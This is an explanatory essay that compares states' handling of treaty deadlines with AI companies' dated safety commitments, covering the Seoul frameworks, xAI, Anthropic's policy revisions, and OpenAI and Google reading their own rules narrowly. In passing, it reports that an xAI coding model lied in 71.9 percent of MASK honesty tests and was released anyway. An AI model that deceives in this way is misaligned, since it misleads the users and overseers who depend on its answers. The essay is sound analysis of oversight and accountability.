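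Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under the treaty, if a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. Ukraine instead wrote to the UN Secretary-General on 18 July 2025 that it had suspended the treaty as of the previous day, whereas Hungary gave six days' notice in the Danube case.

Belgium, Austria and Switzerland formally objected on 17 October, one day before the three-month mark from Ukraine's letter. They probably had the Vienna Convention's minimum period for objections in mind. Norway, New Zealand and Colombia followed, and Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine.

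Ukraine was fighting an invader that used mines on a huge scale and had not promised to stop. A government in that position may see little point in a rule that binds only the side under attack. Because the treaty does not allow withdrawal during a war, Ukraine could only give up a weapon it thought it needed or break the law.

Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* (2025) makes the opposing argument. Mines do most of their harm during and after wars, so a ban that states could suspend in wartime would offer little protection when people most needed it. The withdrawal clause supports this reading. If a state at war cannot end its obligations by withdrawing, the drafters can hardly have meant to let it achieve the same result by suspending them.

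In December 2025, after what Norwegian People's Aid called challenging negotiations, the parties affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension, called on Ukraine to engage within the treaty, and invited it to keep talking with the treaty's officials. They imposed no penalty. Donors also kept funding mine action in Ukraine, which The National reports received 28 percent of all such funding in 2025. Cutting that money would have hurt Ukrainian civilians without reducing the use of mines at the front.

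A review meeting can protect a rule even when it cannot stop a particular breach. The finding did not change what Ukraine did, and by November 2026 the country was using mines dropped from drones and some made with 3D printers, according to The National. But the finding denied other governments a precedent, and it means that Ukraine will still have to destroy its mines and clear its land when the war ends.

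In late November 2026 the treaty had 162 members. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined at roughly the time the five left, so the net loss was two. The damage is greater than that figure suggests, because the three newcomers have not given up nearly as many mines as the 15 million Poland now wants to buy.

Poland can lawfully build one of the largest mine stockpiles in Europe because it left the treaty in peacetime, while Ukraine, which was under attack and stayed in, is in breach. A government that expects a war may conclude from this that it should leave early, and Finland and the Baltic states may well have reasoned that way.

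### States that cannot and states that will not

Whether a meeting or a penalty is the better response depends partly on whether the state is unable or unwilling to comply. A practical test is whether it would comply if it received the money, equipment and time it says it needs. The ozone treaty countries that reported their data once someone paid for the surveys had mostly been unable. Canada was unwilling, because it was rich enough to buy credits and chose not to. Downs and colleagues also describe the developed countries that broke fishing agreements for years as unwilling. Those countries could have monitored their own fleets, but each expected the others to cheat.

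| What to look at | State that cannot comply | State that will not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Its request | Specific help, or a date tied to a plan | An exemption, or no request at all |
| Its response to an offer of help | Accepts it, along with checks on its use | Refuses it or leaves it unused |
| The parts it can already afford | Mostly done | Also late |
| What might change its conduct | Money, advice, a better plan | A loss that it cannot avoid by leaving |

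None of these signs is conclusive. North Korea asked for help that sanctions made almost impossible to provide, so nobody could learn whether it would have used the help. Angola lacked money, but it also sent its own demining teams to other projects. Many late states are probably like Angola, with real difficulties that would shrink if their governments cared more.

Judging each obligation separately is also safer than labelling the whole state. In 2025 Ukraine rejected the ban on using mines, but it also sent the other parties the updated mine clearance plan they had requested. It was willing to clear its land but lacked safe access to much of it. Treating Ukraine as simply defiant would have cut off a clearance programme on which it was still reporting.

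An offer of help can test a government's claim that it lacks money, but only if the offer is real. If the government turns down money that comes with reasonable checks, it loses that excuse, and the other states have a better case for a penalty. The CITES procedure follows roughly this order, with help before penalties, when its members respect the steps.

Help or penalties would have done little to keep Finland or Poland in the Mine Ban Convention. The two countries wanted protection from Russia, and any penalty tied to membership would have ended when they left. A notice period longer than the treaty's six months would have given their allies more time to offer other means of defence, but it might also have led nervous governments to give notice sooner.

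## AI companies' dated commitments and what followed

An AI company that has promised to do something by a certain date can usually edit the promise, because it wrote the promise itself, whereas a state that wants to leave a treaty must first give notice and wait. Some companies have done this since 2024, and others have let the date pass. A few of their commitments specified both a date and what the company would produce, so outsiders can check them much as they check reports on mine clearance.

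### The Seoul deadline

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when a risk reaches a set threshold. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris almost nine months later, on 10 February 2025.

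The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was fairly demanding. Companies had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below them, and say what they would do if a model crossed one. They committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to tell the public how they were implementing these commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

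Four more companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows one addition to the list of signatories, on 7 February 2025, three days before the frameworks were due.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has kept the most useful count of companies that have published a framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) reports that twelve of the twenty companies had done so. The table combines that count with METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and an earlier copy of that list that METR made soon after the Paris summit.

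| What the company had done by December 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework by about the time of the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| Published a draft at the deadline and a full framework in August 2025 | xAI | None |
| Published a framework shortly after the summit | None | NVIDIA |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
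| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

About half the companies met the deadline. That is close to the share of Mine Ban Convention members that filed an annual report in 2025, though a safety framework takes much more work. Nearly all the new frameworks appeared around the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks in its March edition, and the number had not changed nine months later. Some of the remaining companies may have published since.

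The deadline probably had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the companies met in Seoul, but nine others published theirs afterwards, several in the last days before the Paris summit. Some of the nine might have published anyway, since the three leading companies had set an example.

Besides publication, the Seoul text called for capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. Of the twelve frameworks, METR found thresholds in nine and halting conditions in eight. The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, counted more strictly. It concluded in February 2025 that most of the original signatories, including Meta, had failed to meet every part of the commitment, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

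### No notice and no examiner

The Seoul text contained no provision for companies to announce that they would be late. Under the closest provision, companies' ways of meeting the commitments "may evolve", but a company that changes its approach must publish its reasons. This requirement does not cover a company that does nothing.

xAI came nearest to giving notice, by publishing a draft on the due date and promising a better version. Inflection AI is a more typical case. In the UK government press release of May 2024, its co-founder Reid Hoffman called the commitments "a crucial step forward". In December 2025 the company was still on METR's list of those that had published nothing.

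Some of the missing companies may have an excuse. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so a company that no longer builds such models might think it has nothing to write about. It could reasonably say so in public before the deadline. The excuse would be weak for Mistral and Zhipu, which have kept releasing large general-purpose models.

When the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme AI risks, gave Mistral a failing grade in July 2026, the company answered that anyone can download its models, so the businesses that use them can add the controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. That may be a good argument against relying on company frameworks, but Mistral had promised to publish one. Under a treaty, it would have had to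 raise its objection before the deadline, with someone who could respond.

Nobody had that job, because the Seoul text set up no secretariat, committee or review meeting. Each company must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check whether it follows its own framework, so a company could comply by saying that they do not. The Paris summit was the natural place to go through the list, but Wilhelm (2025) recounts in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* that speakers there emphasised the benefits of AI more than its risks.

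The British government had some warning that promises nobody reviewed could fail. At an earlier summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not given the UK's testing institute that access. Computer Weekly reports in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that it asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given this. The ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

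The only examination came from METR, the Midas Project and a few individuals who graded the frameworks on their own websites. They did roughly what the Landmine Monitor does for minefields, but companies can ignore what they publish, whereas the Monitor's findings go to governments that meet every year and can question the state concerned.

### xAI's three months

The draft that xAI (2025) published has the date 10 February 2025 in its file name, so the company had a draft out on the day the Paris summit opened, but it left most of the substance for later. In place of a threshold, xAI wrote "X%" and gave the example that a model might have to score below 15 percent on a test of practical virology. The company said it intended to choose the real tests and thresholds in a future version.

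xAI also said that it expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development". The draft therefore covered no existing model, and outsiders had no way to tell which later ones it would cover, since only xAI knew what it was developing.

Then it set itself a date: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." That made the update due on 10 May 2025. (A second copy of the draft, which xAI posted with the date 20 February, repeats the promise. Counting from there would give 20 May.)

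xAI published no update in May. In July, it released its most capable model without a system card, the report on safety testing that developers usually publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The full framework it later published is dated 20 August 2025, and its opening does not mention the missed date.

The framework was thus a little over three months late by xAI's own date and six months late by the Seoul deadline. Critics have sometimes conflated the two deadlines. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher writes that xAI was six months past its "self-imposed deadline", but she is counting from the Seoul date in February.

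xAI's three-month delay was short by the standards of arms control. Albania was about as late in destroying its chemical weapons, but it destroyed all of them. xAI's August framework replaced the draft's long list of example thresholds with two actual ones, and the company said it planned to add more. Models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

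AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written by a long-standing critic of AI companies' safety work, argues that the second threshold is far too lax and that MASK provides almost no evidence of whether a model pursues hidden goals. It also points out that the Grok 4 safety report accompanying the framework at first named the UK's AI Security Institute as an outside tester. The name was silently removed within two days, but the last-updated date remained 20 August.

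A week after publishing the threshold, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied in 71.9 percent of the MASK tests. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The framework's wording of the threshold contains no such exception.

xAI did better with a date it had not chosen. A revised framework that xAI wrote to comply with a new California law is dated 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. Another version, from xAI (2026), took effect the following June. The company had more practice by then, so the law may not deserve all the credit, but this is the pattern that supporters of the enforcement view would predict.

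By naming a date, xAI left itself open to the charge of missing it. Google and OpenAI were also slow to publish safety reports, but neither had set a date for them. On 2 April 2025 a Google spokesperson said that safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on the market, was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that it had still not appeared a week later. OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after release. If naming a date only exposes companies to criticism, they will learn to promise reports without one.

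### Changing a promise before it falls due

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy committed Anthropic to applying stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), if its models became capable of certain dangerous things. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones, such as a model that could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon.

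The deadlines in such a policy fall due when a model reaches a threshold, and the company measures whether it has. This gives the company some control over when a deadline arrives, which a government facing a fixed date such as 29 April 2012 does not have.

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force still contained no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked.

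Anthropic could also partly defend itself on the substance. It had described capabilities that would require more than ASL-3, such as the ability to give substantial help to a state's weapons programme, and had concluded that the new model did not have them. But it had not set out the safeguards it would apply to a model that did. In February 2026 it acknowledged that it had "intentionally left" the later levels "largely undefined". Whether it broke the 2023 promise depends on whether defining a level means describing the capabilities or the safeguards. It had removed the promise seven months before the release that would have triggered it, and hardly anyone outside the company noticed until afterwards.

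Anthropic changed its security rules much closer to the launch they applied to. Its ASL-3 standard requires protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, no longer required Anthropic to guard against theft by "sophisticated insiders", who include employees who can use the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the standard.

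Anthropic considered the change minor and published a marked-up copy showing the new wording. Critics replied that outsiders could not judge this because they did not know how many employees had such access. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the company would have struggled to meet the older standard.

Also in Anthropic's favour, it had not established that the model needed ASL-3 at all. Anthropic explained that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure was necessary, and that doing so early let it test the protections before they mattered. It was arguably exceeding its obligations. But because it rewrote the rule, it had no shortfall to report. It could instead have kept the old rule, launched the model, and said which part of the standard it did not yet meet and when it would. That would have been advance notice, or at least prompt notice.

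### Dropping the pledge to pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic had pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This was the most important commitment in the early policy. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped it.

Anthropic replaced it with two lists. One contains measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do. The other contains more ambitious measures that it thinks the whole industry should take but does not promise to take alone. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "public goals" and not "hard commitments", and to grade its own progress.

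The announcement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives three reasons for the change:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high.
- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety and now cared more about competitiveness. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them to act.
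- One company might be unable to meet the higher standards. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it had chosen to admit these difficulties and restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. This is close to advance notice, and more candid than many extension requests from mine-affected states.

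The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided together what the late states would have to do, whereas Anthropic gave notice, examined its own reasons and adopted the new terms on the same day, without needing the agreement of any government or rival developer. Under the Seoul text, a company that changes its approach is expected only to give its reasons publicly, and Anthropic did so at length. The provisions whose implementation "may evolve" include the undertaking not to develop a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold.

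Anthropic sharpened its argument in later versions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

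Other AI companies had made similar reservations from the start. In February 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols, and Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable".

Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and works at Anthropic. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. As with hidden weapons, self-reports are unreliable when honesty has severe consequences, so a milder policy could produce more truthful risk assessments. Evidence for this would be a report in which Anthropic admits to a danger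 it would previously have had reason to play down.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the change in July 2024, arguing that companies "can and will easily" discard such policies once they become inconvenient, since investors who fund training runs worth billions will not accept limits on their return. The reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 assessment called the changes "moving the goalposts". They said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse the changes in version 3.0. The reviewers, who include prominent advocates of stricter rules, still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

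The argument about capacity is sound for security but weak for the pause. A company may well be unable to protect its models from the best-equipped spies, but it can always stop training a model. Anthropic had no way to stop without losing ground to competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

That is a serious reason, but it supports the enforcement view of Downs and colleagues. Anthropic kept its promises while doing so was manageable. It reported meeting the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, and replaced the higher levels before they came due. Gallagher, a critic, thinks the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is nearly the company's own diagnosis. Anthropic now writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their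 systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

Until such a body exists, Anthropic has adopted some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It aims to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles a treaty that enters into force once enough states have joined. The weakness is that such confidence is hard to justify without an outside examiner, because each company has to judge the others from what they publish.

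The policy has also become harder to keep track of. Anthropic issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and then five between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 was still the latest in November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning, but anyone who wants to hold the company to a promise must first check whether the current version still includes it.

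### Disputes about what a promise meant

A company can leave its policy unchanged and still avoid an obligation by reading it narrowly. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

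Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz examined the text and did not find it ambiguous. OpenAI may still be telling the truth about what it meant and have drafted the text badly. Treaty parties often have such disputes, but they can take them to a committee or a court, as Hungary did. Here OpenAI both drafted the rule and decided what it meant, and it released the model.

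Google had a similar dispute the same month. It had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the report was only seven days late, but nobody outside Google could have known it was due.

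### The pledges of 2026

The newer pledges provide for outside review. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well its protections work. The first appeared with the policy in February 2026. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report, with access to all or nearly all of the text that Anthropic withholds from the public. Anthropic said at the time that its current models did not yet require outside review, and that it was running trials of such reviews.

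In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. Later that month the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

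| Commitment | Due date | Public report | Reviewer | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul frameworks | February 2025 | Yes | None named | 12 of 20 by December 2025 |
| xAI's updated framework | May 2025 | Yes | None named | August 2025 |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Yes, with some text removed | Experts chosen by Anthropic, in some circumstances | First report in February 2026 |
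| Embedded evaluators | Unclear | Unclear | The evaluators | Unclear in December 2026 |
| White House accord | Unclear | Unclear | An external auditor | Unclear in December 2026 |

The last two pledges are only about three months old, so a lack of visible results would not yet mean much. They provide for a reviewer, which the Seoul commitments did not. An evaluator inside a company could foresee a missed safeguard, as inspectors sometimes could at Russia's destruction plants. But the chemical weapons inspectors' findings went to the other members, and an evaluator who reports only to the company would give outsiders no more warning than they have now.

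An auditor also needs something definite to audit. Gallagher makes this point about a separate document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's law. She considers the document much thinner than Anthropic's main policy. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed it, because it requires so little.

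## How to tell disclosure from ceremonial compliance

A company can comply fully with a thin safety document without changing how it operates. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, gives the standard explanation of why organisations do this.

An organisation's formal structure is the offices, policies and procedures it has on paper. Earlier theories mostly assumed that this structure exists to coordinate the work staff do each day. Meyer and Rowan argued that much of it exists because outsiders expect it. A firm sets up a research department partly because people think a modern firm should have one, and the department brings in money and respect whether or not it invents anything.

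The expected forms often get in the way of the work or clash with each other. Organisations cope by "decoupling" the forms from the work. They keep the forms in place, let staff solve practical problems informally, make their goals vague, and avoid collecting data on whether the forms achieve anything. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals commit to treating patients and try to ignore their cure rates. Inspection becomes a ritual, because a serious inspection would create a public record of the gap between the forms and the work.

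Outsiders often go along with ceremonial compliance. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to take credentials and vague goals at face value, because real checking is less predictable and implies distrust. The parties to the Mine Ban Treaty may have done something similar in 2025, when they described eleven clearance plans in the same words.

Decoupling is most likely when the output is hard to judge. A chemical weapons programme has little room for it because inspectors can weigh nerve gas, but "safety" at an AI company is much harder to measure.

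Meyer and Rowan also describe organisations that handle the gap by promising reform, presenting the present as unworkable and the future as much improved. An advance notice can easily become a promise of this kind. They consider this only a partial solution, because an organisation that promises reform admits that its current arrangements are not good enough. That admission is the useful part of a notice, and a notice without it is only a promise.

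Ceremonial compliance does not require anyone to lie. People who go through the motions in public often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. The paper takes no position on whether decoupled organisations do more harm than good. It offers propositions and suggests ways to test them, but does not test them.

### Signing human rights treaties

Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, applied the idea of ceremonial compliance to governments. They suspected that many governments sign human rights treaties for show, because signing earns respect and nobody enforces the terms. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six main UN human rights treaties by 1992, but its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

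The study covers 153 states from 1976 to 1999. It scores each state from 1 to 5 for each year on how much murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment its government carried out, based mainly on the US State Department's annual reports. It then estimates how the score varied with the number of treaties the state had ratified, allowing for its previous score, income, trade, population and level of democracy. It also counts the international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to which each state's citizens belonged.

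Repression was higher in states that had ratified more treaties and lower in states with more NGO links. The table gives the model's estimates of the chance that an otherwise average state practises "widespread repression", the middle of the five levels.

| Type of state | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, no NGO links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong NGO links | 14% | 26% |
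| Autocracy, no NGO links | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong NGO links | 24% | 37% |

The evidence that treaties are associated with worse repression is weaker than it looks. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for conditions common to all states in a given year, the estimated effect of treaties fell by half and lost statistical significance. They also left out the previous year's score in that version, so the two estimates are not exactly comparable. Ratifications and recorded repression both rose over the period, which could produce a link between them even if neither affected the other. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also acknowledged that they could not tell whether ratification had encouraged repression or had failed to stop governments that were already getting worse.

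The State Department may also have looked harder at states after they ratified, or written more as the years passed. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked this on a random sample of 15 states, 14 of which had ratified the Convention against Torture. They compared what the State Department wrote about torture three years before ratification and three years after, and saw no systematic increase. But in their own figures, the average length rose from about 256 words to 551, and 11 of the 14 accounts got longer. They argued that length follows the level of repression, but the accounts got longer for all eight states whose repression score was the same at both dates. The scores could therefore be biased, though these figures don't prove it.

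The study is decent evidence that signing a treaty does not by itself improve a government's conduct, but only weak evidence that signing makes it worse. The benefit of NGO links held up better, including when the model used earlier years' figures. Part of that apparent benefit may still arise because less repressive governments let their citizens join more groups.

### Reporting under the Convention against Torture

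A government ratifies a treaty once but returns every few years to report and answer questions. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons describe *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019) as the first systematic study of whether self-reporting under a treaty affects human rights.

A party to the Convention against Torture must report within a year of joining and at least every four years after that. A committee of independent experts compares the report with information from NGOs and UN investigators, questions the government's representatives and publishes its recommendations. At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties had never filed a first report, and another 37 had a later one overdue.

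Creamer and Simmons collected data on the reports and estimated how a country's history of reviews related to torture there. They found that repeated reviews brought "modest" improvements. In their theory, a single report does little, but each new round exposes what the government has still not fixed and gives its critics another standard to hold it to.

The committee cannot punish states, so the pressure has to come from inside the country. Creamer and Simmons looked for this pressure in a sample of Latin American countries and found NGOs writing rival reports, newspapers covering the reviews and legislators debating the recommendations. They argue that even an evasive report can be useful, because filing it gives others an occasion to contradict it.

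The evidence shows that autocracies are about as likely to report as other states, but they often whitewash their records. Established democracies generally admit shortcomings. New democracies report less often, but their reports tend to be exceptionally good. Counting reports would therefore rank some of the least honest governments above some of the most honest.

Governments also copy their neighbours. In an earlier paper, *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), Creamer and Simmons found that whether a government reports depends heavily on whether nearby countries do, as well as on its own commitment and capacity. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organisations adopt forms that others around them already use.

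The main doubt about the 2019 result is whether reporting itself reduces torture. Governments with good records were no more likely to report, which rules out the simplest objection. But reformers who come to power might both start reporting and reduce torture. New democracies seem to wait to report until they are ready to face the questions, which fits this explanation well. Torture is also hard to detect, and a review that encourages victims to come forward could make a country look worse just as it improves.

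The two studies are compatible, because one is mostly about signing and the other about repeated public questioning. In both, much of the effect depends on organised outsiders. This is less encouraging for AI companies than for governments, because a company has no voters or legislature. Its employees, customers and regulators would have to fill that role.

### Five tests for a report

The treaty cases and this research suggest five things to look for in any report, whether it comes from a government or a company.

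One test is whether the state disclosed the failure before the deadline, because afterward others can usually see it for themselves. Israel's data would have shown its breach anyway by the time its letter reached the ozone secretariat.

Damaging facts in a state's report are better evidence of honesty than flattering ones, because the state had a reason to leave them out.

**Does the plan have quantities and dates?** Vague goals are one of the main means of decoupling, because nobody can show that a government failed to "strengthen controls". Saint Vincent's plan is easier to check, since anyone can compare it with the country's imports of cooling gases.

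**Can someone independent contradict it?** That person needs access to the facts and freedom to publish.

**Did conduct or resources change afterwards?** A new budget, a new schedule or a cancelled launch is better evidence of real disclosure than a new policy. The change might have happened anyway, so it helps to know what the state was doing before it reported.

Here is how four reports from earlier in this history do.

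| Test | US notice on chemical weapons, 2006 | Syria's monthly reports under Assad | Angola's mine clearance request, 2025 | xAI's draft framework, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline | Yes, by six years | Filed regularly | Yes, by nine months | On the day |
| Facts that hurt | Yes, it expected to miss even the extended date | No, it left out hidden weapons | Yes, some of them only after questions | Few, though it admitted that thresholds were still to come |
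| Quantities and dates | Partly, since the plan stopped at 2012 | Yes, for declared weapons only | Yes, but above the rate it expected | A date for the update, "X%" for a threshold |
| Independent contradiction | Yes, by inspectors | Yes, and inspectors did contradict it | Partly, by outside monitors | Only on what it published |
| Change afterwards | Destruction finished in 2023, as US law also required | None until the government fell | Too early to tell | A fuller framework, three months late |

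A skilled writer can make a report punctual, detailed and even a little self-critical whatever the state is doing, and admitting a small failure can distract from a larger one that the state is hiding. Independent checking and changed conduct deserve more weight because they are much harder to fake. A report that fails both of these tests deserves little trust, however well it does on the others.

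Failing one test does not prove bad faith, though. A small government may report late because two people do all its environmental paperwork. A company may withhold security details because publishing them would help thieves. In such cases, it makes sense to ask whether the government or company could satisfy the test another way. The company, for example, could show the details to an outside expert who can publish a conclusion.

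### What the company scorecards measure

Several groups now grade AI companies on what they disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the companies' promises to a government. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Biden administration's eight voluntary commitments, which included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting on safety.

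The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They had disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, which is a lot for yes-or-no questions, and the team attributed this largely to the commitments' vague wording and uneven documentation.

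The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13, though it had joined about a year after the others. The individual indicators are more informative than the totals.

| Indicator | Companies given the point, out of 16 | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 | Published descriptions of its capabilities |
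| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Membership of a US government consortium |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 | Published statements of what users should not do |
| Take part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | Mostly membership of an industry association |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 | Agreements giving a US institute access to models |
| Test for all the risks the commitments name | 2 | Published test exercises covering each area |
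| Have a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Anthropic's security standard |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | Nothing that met the criteria |

Companies scored best where evidence was least burdensome to provide. All sixteen described what their models can do, which also helps promote the models. OpenAI, the top scorer, did not get the point for reporting its model's limitations. Every company got credit for joining the consortium, although Wang and colleagues could not establish that members shared information about risks there.

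Companies scored highest on the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent. The eight companies that made no models producing either all got full marks. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse. Wang and colleagues explain that they gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. That rule is consistent, but it rewards form, which a reader worried about ceremonial compliance would want to discount.

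Companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the average can't exceed 20.8 because none of the other five companies met all three indicators.) A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company leaves its weights unprotected. Some of the eleven largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published something on two of the three indicators, so the need for secrecy is a poor reason to publish nothing.

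Judged by the five tests, the study by Wang and colleagues examines documents more than conduct. The commitments had no completion dates and almost no quantities. The study excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. This made the comparison fairer, but it also meant no independent evidence could lower a score.

The study also has no baseline from before 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Two extra months can hardly explain that gap, and Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Downs and colleagues described the same problem, that high compliance may only show that the commitments were easy to meet. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after signing that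 lists what they did for each commitment and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

Other scorecards have different weaknesses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired the White House study, scores companies on 100 questions about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, probably partly because the questions changed from the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model.

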